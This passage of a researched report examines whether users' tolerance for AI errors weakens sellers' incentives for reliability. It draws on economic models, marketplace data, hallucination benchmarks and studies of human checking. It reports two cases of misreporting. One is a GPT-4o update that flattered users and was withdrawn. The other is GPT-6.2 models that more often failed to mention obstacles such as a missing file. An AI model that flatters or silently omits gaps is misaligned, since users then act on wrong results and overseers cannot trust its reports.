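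At the end of the month, everyone would use the AI for the same serious task, such as reviewing payment instructions it had drafted, with a substantial bonus at risk and a few unflagged errors planted in the instructions. The researchers would record how often people opened the original invoices and how many errors they caught. If workers who had spent the month without penalties checked less than those who had faced them, their low-stakes practice would be the likely cause. The researchers would also compare both groups with people who had done the trivial tasks without AI, to see whether the penalty-free workers had become less careful than usual or the penalised workers more careful.

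The same experiment could separate the three routes:

- To isolate beliefs, the researchers could tell some participants exactly how often the AI gets payment instructions wrong. If the difference in checking disappeared among them, mistaken beliefs had probably caused it. If it remained, habit would be the more likely explanation.
- To isolate skill, they could make some participants compare every payment with its invoice. Workers who still missed more errors would have a problem that more frequent checking could not solve.

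Researchers could also switch some people to a different AI for the serious task. A belief about one chatbot should weaken when the chatbot changes, but a general habit of accepting AI text might not. They could repeat the test weeks later to see whether any difference lasts, since one that disappeared after a day of serious work would be much less worrying.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 60% of the penalised workers opened the invoice for a given payment and 50% of the others did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group. Johnson had 52 participants in total, and Schlicker and colleagues had 48.

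Researchers also can't ethically plant errors in real prescriptions or payments, so the stakes would have to be a bonus or a convincing simulation. People may be more careful when a patient's life really depends on them. On the other hand, participants who know they are in an experiment may watch for planted errors, and one month is a short time to form a habit that could take years to develop at work.

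## In theory, does tolerance for errors lower the reliability that sellers supply?

Economic theory suggests that tolerance for errors can lower reliability in two situations. In the first, a seller has to offer everyone the same product, so casual users' tolerance may lower its quality for people with more to lose from errors. In the second, customers don't notice errors, or notice them and stay, so preventing errors earns the seller little. If sellers can offer several versions and buyers can tell them apart, tolerant users mostly affect the quality of the version they receive.

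### The marginal buyer

In 1975, the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist charging a single price chooses quality to suit the marginal buyer, who thinks the product is barely worth its price. Suppose a transcription service could halve its errors at a cost of $2 a month per customer. The improvement is worth $5 to the average customer but only $1 to the marginal ones. If the service raises its price by $1, it keeps the marginal customers but loses money on the improvement, and if it raises the price by more, they leave. With enough customers like them, the service will leave the errors in, although its customers as a group would gain from removing them.

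Spence's reasoning supports the worry about good-enough norms if the marginal buyers tolerate errors, but they may not. Students might pay twice the price for the service as it is, while a hospital hesitates because of the errors. The hospital is then the marginal buyer, and by the same reasoning the seller will make the product more accurate than the average customer would pay for.

Both cases assume that everyone gets the same quality. In a model by Sibly (2007), cost or politics forces the monopolist to offer a single quality. Software companies can usually sell a cheap version alongside a premium one. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out how a monopolist would design such a range. Buyers who care most about quality get as much of it as they would in a competitive market, though they pay more. The monopolist makes the cheap version worse than it would be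 under competition, because a better one would tempt premium buyers to switch.

For example, suppose each unit of quality is worth 2 to casual buyers and 3 to demanding ones, and making a product of quality x costs x²/2. Competing firms would offer qualities of 2 and 3. A monopolist facing equal numbers of each type would still offer demanding buyers a quality of 3, but would lower the quality of the cheaper version to 1. If casual buyers outnumber demanding ones by four to one, the quality of the cheaper version rises to 1.75, because the monopolist has fewer premium sales to lose to it.

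An influx of tolerant users therefore improves the cheap version without changing the premium one. Premium quality falls only if demanding buyers become more tolerant. If they came to value a unit of quality at 2.5 instead of 3, the monopolist would offer them a quality of 2.5. The effect of good-enough norms in a market with tiers therefore depends heavily on whether they bring in new casual users or change the standards of people doing serious work. According to *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988), regulators can also protect casual buyers with a minimum quality standard, which improves what those buyers get and has no effect on the top version.

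### Sellers with something to lose

These models assume that buyers can see quality. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what may happen when they can't. If buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, they pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, the average car for sale gets worse, and the price falls again. An AI product with many silent errors is a little like a used car, since its buyers can't easily tell it from a better one.

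Most people buy a used car once, however, and use an AI service again and again, so a careless seller may lose future income. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which many competing sellers buy answers from AI developers' models and resell them to users:

1. Each seller picks a model and a price, and keeps to both.
2. Users choose a seller and pay the price every period.
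3. In each period, the seller decides how much effort to spend on checking the user's answer before delivering it. The user can't see this effort.
4. If the answer is wrong, the user notices and leaves the market for good. If it is right, the user stays for another period.

The error rate falls as the seller's effort rises:

h = h₀ × exp(−βe)

- h is the probability that the delivered answer is wrong.
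- h₀ is the model's own error rate, before the seller does any checking.
- e is the seller's effort.
- β measures how well effort removes errors.

A seller could save money by secretly skipping the effort. Losing a customer is a deterrent only if that customer is profitable, so the price has to exceed the seller's costs. Competition pushes it down to the lowest level that still makes the effort worthwhile:

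p = k + c(e) × (1 + R), where R = (1 − d + dh) / (d(h₀ − h))

- k is the fee for using the model.
- c(e) is the cost of effort.
- d is the discount factor, which measures how much the seller values income in the next period compared with income now.
- R is the markup, as a multiple of the cost of effort.

The markup has to be larger when sellers are impatient, or when effort makes little difference to the error rate. If sellers cared only about the present, no price would make them check anything.

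### How the mix of users matters

Users in the model are either high-stakes or tolerant. In the paper's numerical example, a high-stakes user gains 3 from a right answer and loses 10 from a wrong one, while a tolerant user gains 1 and loses 1.5. Effort e costs e²/8, β is 0.7 and d is 0.95. Sellers can use model A, which is wrong 20% of the time and costs 0.05, or model B, which is wrong 13% of the time and costs 0.30.

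Iyidogan and Ozkes prove that, for a given model, effort rises with the share of high-stakes users. The table gives results for four markets, calculated for this report from the paper's formulas.

| High-stakes users | Model used | Seller's effort | Error rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.88 | 10.8% | 0.31 |
| 20% | A | 1.3 | 8.0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | B | 1.35 | 5.1% | 0.82 |
| All | B | 1.9 | 3.4% | 1.17 |

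This supports the worry, since every high-stakes user gets worse answers when the market has more tolerant users. The error rate is a better guide to reliability than effort is. When the share of high-stakes users passes about 26%, sellers switch to model B and their effort drops from about 1.4 to 1.0, but the error rate still falls slightly.

The paper mistakenly puts these services' error rate below 2% once effort levels off at about 1.97. At that level of effort, the paper's own formula gives an error rate of about 5% with model A, or 3% with model B.

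Effort probably levels off at 1.97 because of the tolerant users. With model A, sustaining that effort requires a price of about 0.87, which is also what the service is then worth to a tolerant user. Any more effort would make the service too expensive for them, and the theoretical model requires a contract that both groups will accept. If only high-stakes users used model A, sellers would raise their effort to about 2.4.

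### Letting each group have its own contract

This result depends largely on the assumption that everyone gets the same contract. Suppose that 20% of users are high-stakes and sellers can offer two contracts, matching the first and last rows of the table. Tolerant users would then have an error rate of 10.8% instead of 8.0%, but pay 0.31 instead of 0.50. High-stakes users would pay 1.17, and their error rate would fall from 8.0% to 3.4%. Both groups would be better off by the paper's measure, the total value a user expects over time, and neither would prefer the other's contract.

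So sellers would have good reason to separate the two groups, and tolerant users would then no longer lower quality for anyone else. Separating them is easiest when reliability comes from work done for each customer, such as checking an answer before delivery. It is harder when reliability comes from training the underlying model, because a developer may not think it worthwhile to train a separate model for hospitals. Tolerant customers could then reduce the developer's incentive to build a more reliable model. But if the developer builds one to attract hospitals, it can sell that model to everybody.

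### Errors that customers don't notice

Iyidogan and Ozkes also assume that users notice every error. This report's own extension of their model lets users notice only a share, q. A wrong answer then drives the customer away with probability q, and the markup factor becomes:

R = (1 − d + dqh) / (dq(h₀ − h))

When q is smaller, the seller loses fewer customers by cutting effort, so it has less reason to maintain effort. Customers also stay longer, which makes each one more valuable, but this only partly offsets the first effect. For model A at an effort of 1, the required price rises from about 0.36 when users notice every error to about 0.625 when they notice one in five.

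Even these prices are too low to sustain full effort, because the paper's condition only ensures that a seller prefers full effort to none. A seller charging 0.36 would earn the most by quietly cutting its effort from 1 to about 0.55. The last column of the table gives the price at which a seller wouldn't gain from a partial cut either.

| Errors noticed | Price that deters zero effort | Price that also deters partial cuts |
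|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.625 | 1.48 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.42 |

At an effort of 1, the service is worth about 0.75 to a tolerant user and 1.71 to a high-stakes user, counting the harm from errors they don't notice. If users notice half of the errors, the price that deters sellers from partly cutting effort is too high for tolerant users. If they notice one in ten, it is too high for everyone, and no seller can profitably offer that much effort.

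Sellers might instead keep the price the same and put in less effort. At a price of 0.72, a seller whose customers notice every error puts in an effort of 1 and gets 10% of answers wrong. If customers notice only one error in five, the seller does best with an effort of about 0.59 and gets 13% of answers wrong.

The extension applies equally to people who notice an error and stay anyway, because the seller cares only about whether they leave. A hospital that never catches mistakes therefore gives its seller no more reason to be careful than a student who notices them and doesn't mind. Workers who sensibly skip checks, as in the model by Huang and colleagues, also weaken the seller's incentive to be careful. Separate contracts can't fix this, because a seller could charge for a premium service and secretly provide a cheaper one.

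The model probably exaggerates how much depends on each user's vigilance. In the model, a seller loses at most one customer per error, but in practice an angry customer can warn others. If a hospital's complaint reaches twenty more hospitals, a seller may have to be careful even if users notice few errors. But real customers don't usually leave after a single mistake, which makes the threat of losing them weaker than in the model.

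### When reliability varies from task to task

A user may also know a product's average error rate but not how reliable it is for a particular task. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) represents tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of long gaps.

Users run into those gaps more often than one would expect from an average. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and another of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the longer one, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres.

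In the main version of the model, the expected error is 1/(3λ), where λ is the density of points the AI knows. The expected payoff from relying on the AI for everything is 1 − 1/(3λT), where T is the user's tolerance for error. People use the AI only if this payoff is at least zero. T is low when the stakes are high or checking is difficult.

When λ is 1, a user with a tolerance of 1 adopts the AI, but one with a tolerance of 0.25 refuses it. If the developer raises λ to 1.2, the tolerant user's payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.72. The demanding user still refuses until λ reaches about 1.33. Smaller improvements earn the developer nothing from demanding users, which may discourage it from making gradual progress towards what they need.

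In the same model, tolerant people adopt the AI first, so the next customers to win are always more demanding than the existing ones. By Spence's reasoning, a developer that wants to grow should therefore care a lot about reliability. Iyidogan and Ozkes reach a more pessimistic result partly because their high-stakes users gain three times as much from a right answer. These users will pay for the service even when it is fairly unreliable, which usually makes the tolerant users the marginal ones. Whether tolerance lowers reliability may thus depend on who is closest to taking up AI or giving it up, which neither paper measures.

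Showing users where the AI is reliable would also reward developers for gradual progress. A demanding user who could see the likely error on each task would use the AI for the safe ones and do the rest by hand. Any improvement would then be worth something to her, even if the AI remained too unreliable to use for everything.

Without such information, buyers may rely on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Gans points out that when a benchmark counts every gap equally, filling a short gap raises a developer's score as much as filling a long one. On the bridge, a new support in the middle of the 8-metre span would reduce users' average error 16 times as much as one in the middle of the 2-metre span. If short gaps are cheaper to fill, developers will fill those first. Employers can also buy an AI that does well on benchmarks but makes their workers worse off if the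 workers rely on it for everything. Sellers can therefore profit from poor reliability even when nobody tolerates errors, because buyers are relying on scores that don't reflect how well the AI serves its users.

Buyers who do know how an AI's errors are spread across tasks may choose different products depending on what they have at stake. In a further version of the model, Gans makes large errors disproportionately harmful and compares a product with a lower average error to one with fewer extreme failures. Users with little at stake choose the lower average error, and those with more at stake choose fewer extreme failures. This supports the opposing view that markets adjust to the stakes, but Gans takes both products as given and doesn't show that building the safer one would be profitable.

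### Companies that build on AI

Many people use AI through a company that didn't develop it, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing firms. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. An accident, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, leads to fines for the firm or damages its reputation.

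Firms invest more in safety when the penalty for an accident is larger. In a simple case where doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, the amount of data a firm wants is proportional to the square root of the penalty. If customers became more forgiving and the penalty halved, firms would use about 29% less safety data and have about 41% more accidents. Of these models, this one gives the most direct support for the worry that tolerance lowers reliability. But the penalty is specific to one industry, so forgiving a travel agency's chatbot wouldn't by itself lower the penalty for a hospital's accidents.

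Competition, by contrast, generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. In the model's simple case, five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) invest about 53% more than the industry's profit-maximising level. That is still around 3% below the level that would be best for firms and customers combined, even before counting any direct harm to customers from accidents.

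The developer, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because its fees capture only part of what safer models are worth to the firms. Firms that do their own safety training make up the shortfall, but each pays for work the developer could have done once for all of them. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, so the model can't show whether competition would also make firms careful about catastrophic ones.

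### Who gets the tools for oversight

Sellers can also skimp on features other than reliability. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) asks how much of two features a single provider would put in its cheap and expensive AI products. One is autonomy, the share of a task that the AI may do by itself. The other is the richness of the interface, which includes activity logs, approval controls and other tools for guiding and overseeing the AI. A richer interface also reduces the AI's errors.

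Users differ in their readiness to delegate, meaning how much they would gain from handing a task to an AI that did it perfectly. Under fairly general conditions, a seller profits most by offering users with greater readiness a more autonomous AI and a richer interface. Users with less readiness get weaker oversight tools, but their AI also does less by itself.

The provider may limit autonomy in its cheaper products even when the AI could safely do more, because premium customers would otherwise be tempted to switch to them. The seller in Mussa and Rosen's model has the same motive, but here the limits may protect people who oversee the AI poorly, by leaving them to do more of the work themselves.

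Those users especially need protection. The AI in the model has a private estimate of its own reliability and either offers to continue or stops. Its objective counts the quality of the work but not the value of the user doing the task herself, so it sometimes offers to continue when she would rather it stopped. If doing the task herself is worth 1 to her and perfect delegation is worth 2, the AI offers to continue at half the reliability she would want. If perfect delegation is worth only 1.25, it offers at a fifth of the reliability she would want. She can still refuse, but she doesn't know how reliable the AI is.

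The results suggest that casual users will get weaker tools for catching mistakes even if they would like better ones. They don't show that tolerance for errors lowers reliability, because the provider in this model can't choose the AI's underlying reliability, and readiness to delegate is not the same as tolerance for errors.

Caro-Burnett also scored 35 AI products and deployments from May 2026 on autonomy and interface richness. Among 14 commercial general-purpose products, those with more autonomy nearly always had richer interfaces, with a correlation of 0.90. Across all 35, the correlation was 0.55. These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Caro-Burnett hand-picked the products and used ChatGPT to help score them. More autonomous products may also need more controls to be usable, regardless of pricing strategy.

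## What do AI buyers pay for, and do suppliers respond?

Companies that build products on AI readily pay for stronger models. It's harder to tell whether they also pay for fewer errors, because the main studies of the market measure price and capability (how hard a task a model can manage at all) but not reliability. A stronger model usually makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but it may also guess more often when it doesn't know something, so a company that pays for a stronger model isn't necessarily paying for reliability.

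Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to models from nearly every AI company. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and can switch models by changing one line of code. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, so researchers can study buyers' actual choices rather than their stated preferences.

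### How buyers respond to price and capability

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) linked weekly OpenRouter usage to list prices and benchmark scores for 261 AI model versions. Among otherwise similar versions, a 10% higher price went with about 7% less usage. Buyers responded much more strongly to capability. The estimates imply that a version's usage rises by roughly 30% when its capability rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same effect as a price cut of about a third.

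Buyers probably care more about price than this estimate suggests. If a 10% price increase reduced usage by only 7%, sellers could earn more by raising prices, and it would be odd that they hadn't. Zhang and colleagues point out that expensive versions may have unmeasured advantages, which would hide some of the effect of price.

Reliability may be one of those advantages, and it may also account for some of the apparent demand for capability. The capability estimate moved by only 5% when the researchers compared versions from the same developer and allowed for quarterly changes in that developer's standing, so a good brand can't explain much of this demand. But if each developer's most capable version is also its most reliable, this comparison can't show which quality buyers are paying for.

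Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how traffic varies with price when the model stays the same. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so several companies often host the same one at different prices. A host that charged 10% more got about 11% less traffic, partly because OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host for many customers, takes price into account. More expensive hosts tended to be faster, but price had no clear relation to the other features the researchers tested.

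Buyers in 2025 also paid a large premium for qualities that benchmarks didn't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to only 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The researchers suggest that buyers may have valued closed models for unmeasured abilities, brand, privacy or customer support. Reliability could be another reason.

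By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their usage was still growing, but usage of other models had grown much faster. The 23% is a share of tokens, which understates the share of spending that goes to expensive models.

*State of AI* (2026), an industry study with OpenRouter, interprets the weak overall response to price as a sign that many users will pay more for "quality, capabilities, or stability". A buyer might want only one of these. The study also describes companies paying high prices for critical tasks while many hobbyists choose cheap models, as the opposing view would predict.

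### Do buyers with more to lose pay more?

Prices for different kinds of work fit that description less well. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter customers in late 2025 paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). They paid $0.17 for translation and only $0.16 for legal work, even though a wrong legal answer can do far more harm than a badly ranked web page.

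The legal figure may not represent lawyers in general. Legal work makes up less than 1% of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, so a few customers sorting documents in bulk could pull the average down. The figure also excludes law firms that buy specialised products or negotiate their own contracts. A lawyer may also use a cheap model to find a clause and then read the clause herself.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly buyers respond to capability in each kind of work. The table uses their estimates to show how much extra usage a version would gain if it were a tenth of a standard deviation more capable.

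| Use | Extra usage |
|---|---|
| Programming | 35% |
| Role-play | 25% |
| Finance | 25% |
| Health | 17% |
| Legal | 16% |
| Trivia | 6% |

Health and legal work come below role-play in the table, though the estimates in the middle are too imprecise to rank. Both should be near the top if buyers care most about quality where errors do the most damage. Programming may come first because its errors are easy to notice, since a program with a mistake in it often fails to run. That would fit the theory that sellers earn more from reliability when customers can see it. But programming is also difficult, and buyers may need a strong model to do it at all.

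Companies could choose a model for each task based on the stakes, using a cheap one for memos and a better one for contracts. Few seemed to do so in 2025. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% to 50% in two years. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the firms were only trying out the others. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once, but OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch between models.

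If most of a company's work is routine, it may choose a single model that is good enough for that work and then use it for contracts too. Its tolerance for errors in routine work would then affect serious work through the purchasing decision, even if no employee had become careless.

### What a higher price buys

By late 2026, AI prices varied very widely. The figures below come from *Meta*, a page by the testing organisation Artificial Analysis that compares Meta's models in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. The words in brackets are the models' effort settings.

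| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 minutes |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 minutes |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 minutes |

Muse Wonder costs about 50 times as much as Muse Ember and scores eight points higher. If those eight points meant eight more tasks done properly out of every 100, the extra $6.81 per task would come to about $85 for each failure avoided. That is a low price for avoiding a failure in a contract but a high one for a memo. The same $6.81 would also pay for ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, so an expensive model has to compete with a cheap one checked by a person.

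The strongest models score far higher. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 at maximum effort. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 50 at $10.85 a task on an almost identical version of Artificial Analysis' index. Earlier results aren't comparable because the previous version of the index, on which Fable 5.1 scored 66, used different tests.

None of these scores measures reliability. A model can gain eight points by solving harder problems while making as many careless mistakes as before on easy ones. Artificial Analysis publishes a chart headed "Reliability", but it shows how often requests fail with an error message, a usage limit or a timeout, and doesn't measure whether the responses are correct. Muse Ember and Muse Wonder both had a failure rate of 0.0% on this chart at maximum effort.

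Failed requests matter to buyers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats the choice of a host as a trade-off between cost, waiting time, speed and risk, with weights that depend on the task. But outages are obvious to everyone, so a careless host soon gets complaints about them, while silent errors draw none until someone finds them.

Effort settings let buyers pay for more quality on a particular task without changing models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, moving from the second-highest effort setting to the highest raised its score from 65 to 66 and its cost from $2.72 to $3.76 a task. These settings make it easier for sellers to serve casual and demanding customers separately, which in theory protects demanding customers from getting lower quality because others accept it. They help most when buyers can tell in advance which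 tasks need the extra effort.

### Why companies often add people instead

Companies that use AI agents have often dealt with unreliability by limiting what the agents do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that reliability was the greatest difficulty in developing agents. In the survey, 68% of agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. Most teams used models without further training.

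Agents have improved much since then, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date. The study also focused mainly on deployed agents, so it can't show how many projects companies dropped because of errors. WalkMe's survey showed that individual workers sometimes give up on AI tools, though not necessarily because of errors.

Adding a reviewer can be the cheaper solution. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* explains that AI systems have large upfront costs, which a company can recover only if it uses the system widely enough. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* also emphasises the role of fixed costs in decisions to automate.

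Suppose an AI system drafts letters for an insurer and gets 12% of them wrong, at a cost of $50 per error. The insurer could spend $500,000 adapting the system to cut the error rate to 2%. That would save $5 a letter, so the insurer would have to send 100,000 letters to recover the money. If it sends only 20,000, it would do better to pay a reviewer $2 a letter. The review would cost $40,000 and save $60,000 even if the reviewer caught only half the errors.

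This insurer pays to reduce errors, but this spending gives the AI developer no reason to improve its model. A developer could spread the cost of the same improvement over thousands of customers. It has less reason to fix a problem that only one insurer has, and may not know the problem exists.

AI can also do the reviewing. The software company studied by He and colleagues, for example, came to rely much more on automated AI reviews as its output grew. Buyers can therefore pay for reliability by buying more AI, and in OpenRouter's data that spending would look like ordinary demand for tokens.

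### Have error rates fallen?

Tests show that models answer many more factual questions correctly than they used to, but that their tendency to guess has not fallen steadily. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

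In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found the lowest rate, 28%, in Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. Newer models have gone in both directions:

- Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had cut its rate by 35 points, to 38%, by declining to answer more often. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same.
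- Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 answered seven points more of the questions correctly than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points, to 50%.
- In September, Claude Fable 5.1 set a record for accuracy, at 67.2%, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The rate for Fable 5 was 63.6%.

The hallucination rate alone can mislead, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer chances to guess. Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of those, so about 24% of all its responses were wrong. A model that answered only 30% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 40% would seem more cautious, but 28% of its responses would be wrong.

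Muse Spark 1.1 became more reliable by this measure, nearly halving its wrong answers. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave more wrong answers than before. Its accuracy can't have been above the record of 67.2%, so its extra guessing must have outweighed its extra knowledge and raised wrong answers by at least two points. It still scored better overall because it gained more right answers than wrong ones.

More expensive models weren't reliably more cautious about guessing. According to The Decoder, buyers of Claude Fable 5 paid double for an Intelligence Index score 5.7% higher, and its hallucination rate was middling. Fable 5 cost $3.14 a task in September, whereas Artificial Analysis had estimated about $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1, which guessed much less. A buyer might reasonably prefer Fable 5 for its greater knowledge, but not to avoid confident guesses.

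AA-Omniscience tests recall of specialist facts. Products that look facts up should make fewer recall errors, and the test doesn't measure how often an agent completes the same task twice. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task repeatedly and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

### Tests that reward guessing

Models guess partly because most tests have given no credit for saying "I don't know." Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing an answer correctly. On a test that counts only right answers, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to build a model that always guesses.

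Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They proposed telling models how confident they must be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. When the required confidence is 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is exactly 75% sure breaks even on average, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

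AA-Omniscience appeared about two months later and deducts one point for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. It is now one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking, so wrong guesses lower a developer's score there. But a one-point penalty suits users who lose no more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

The table compares Fable 5.1 with an imaginary model that knows exactly as much but has Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate of 28%.

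| Scoring rule | Fable 5.1 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 67 | 67 |
| A wrong answer loses 1 point | 43 | 58 |
| A wrong answer loses 4 points | −28 | 30 |

Someone who loses four times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would be worse off accepting Fable 5.1's answers to these questions than not asking, but would benefit from using the cautious model. The two models tie when ranked by right answers. The comparison slightly overstates the cautious model's advantage, because a real cautious model would also withhold some right answers.

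More tests now penalise models for making things up. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* includes a legal test with a "hallucination-gated" pass rate, and a measure of whether answers are truthful, admit uncertainty and avoid flattery. Such tests make it easier for a seller to profit from a cautious model, if buyers look at the results. Buyers who look only at the overall index will see less of the effect of these tests, because the index also counts coding and science.

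### Users who prefer agreeable answers

User ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

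Errors that buyers prefer are a harder problem for a market than errors they only tolerate. A person who forgives the word "qubits" in a subtitle would still prefer the right word. But someone whose business plan has a serious flaw may prefer a model that praises the plan, and give that model a higher rating. The seller then has a reason to introduce such errors as well as to leave them uncorrected.

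The episode also supports the opposing view, since users complained publicly and OpenAI reversed the update within days. But the flattery was blatant, and a milder tendency to agree might have pleased users for much longer without anyone objecting.

### Faults that buyers don't see

OpenRouter's customers switch models quickly, which should keep sellers careful. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its share of revenue within about 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies take around four-fifths of the lost share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

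MIT FutureTech, however, reports that new models rarely draw demand from other developers' users. Both findings can be true because the market grew quickly, so a version could lose most of its share as rivals won the new business, even if few of its customers cut their spending. Revenue on OpenRouter rose about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. Among versions still on sale after a year, the typical one earned only 8% less than near its launch.

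Neither source shows buyers leaving because of errors. Customers moved when something better or cheaper appeared. This fast turnover may protect a seller whose model makes errors that buyers don't notice right away. A leading version typically loses three-quarters of its share within about five months of its launch period. If buyers need six months to discover that it misreports figures, most of the business it could have lost will already be gone. The discovery could still hurt the developer's reputation and sales of its next version.

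OpenAI disclosed a fault of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The release still gave OpenAI the second-highest-scoring model on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

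Suppose an AI agent has to total a company's sales from twelve monthly files, and the March file is missing. If the agent reports this, the user can find the file. If it adds up the other eleven without mentioning the gap, the user may never notice the error, and so have no reason to complain or choose another model. Even a buyer willing to pay a great deal for reliability can't reward the more honest agent without a test that reveals the difference.

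In this case the supplier, OpenAI, looked for the fault itself and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Companies that use the same models in their own software may have to write similar instructions, which they will do only if they know about the problem.

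## What keeps checking and reliability up where errors are costly?

Reviewers catch more of an AI's errors when checking is easy and when they find out what they have missed. A compulsory "approve" button does much less by itself. Most of the experiments on users were short, so they can't show whether the effects last. Other remedies act on sellers, by helping buyers recognise reliable products or by making errors more expensive.

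### Making people think before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that stops people from accepting an AI's answer automatically. It may make them give their own answer first, wait before seeing the AI's, or consider why the AI could be wrong. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations of the AI's reasoning. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A seller who builds such a step into a product may lose customers to a rival without one, so employers may have to insist on it.

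Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In a study by Schlicker and colleagues, judging first also didn't help the doctors and students who classified heart sounds.

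Thinking harder helps only if it can reveal the error. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. If an AI adds up a travel claim, a link from each figure to its receipt makes checking easier, but a paragraph about how carefully it did the sum doesn't.

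Forcing users to check the AI's output also takes time. Suppose a design adds 30 seconds to each of 100 decisions a day, the AI gets five of them wrong, and the share of errors that the user catches rises from 40% to 60%. The user then spends 50 more minutes a day to catch one more error, which is worthwhile for prescriptions but not for subtitles.

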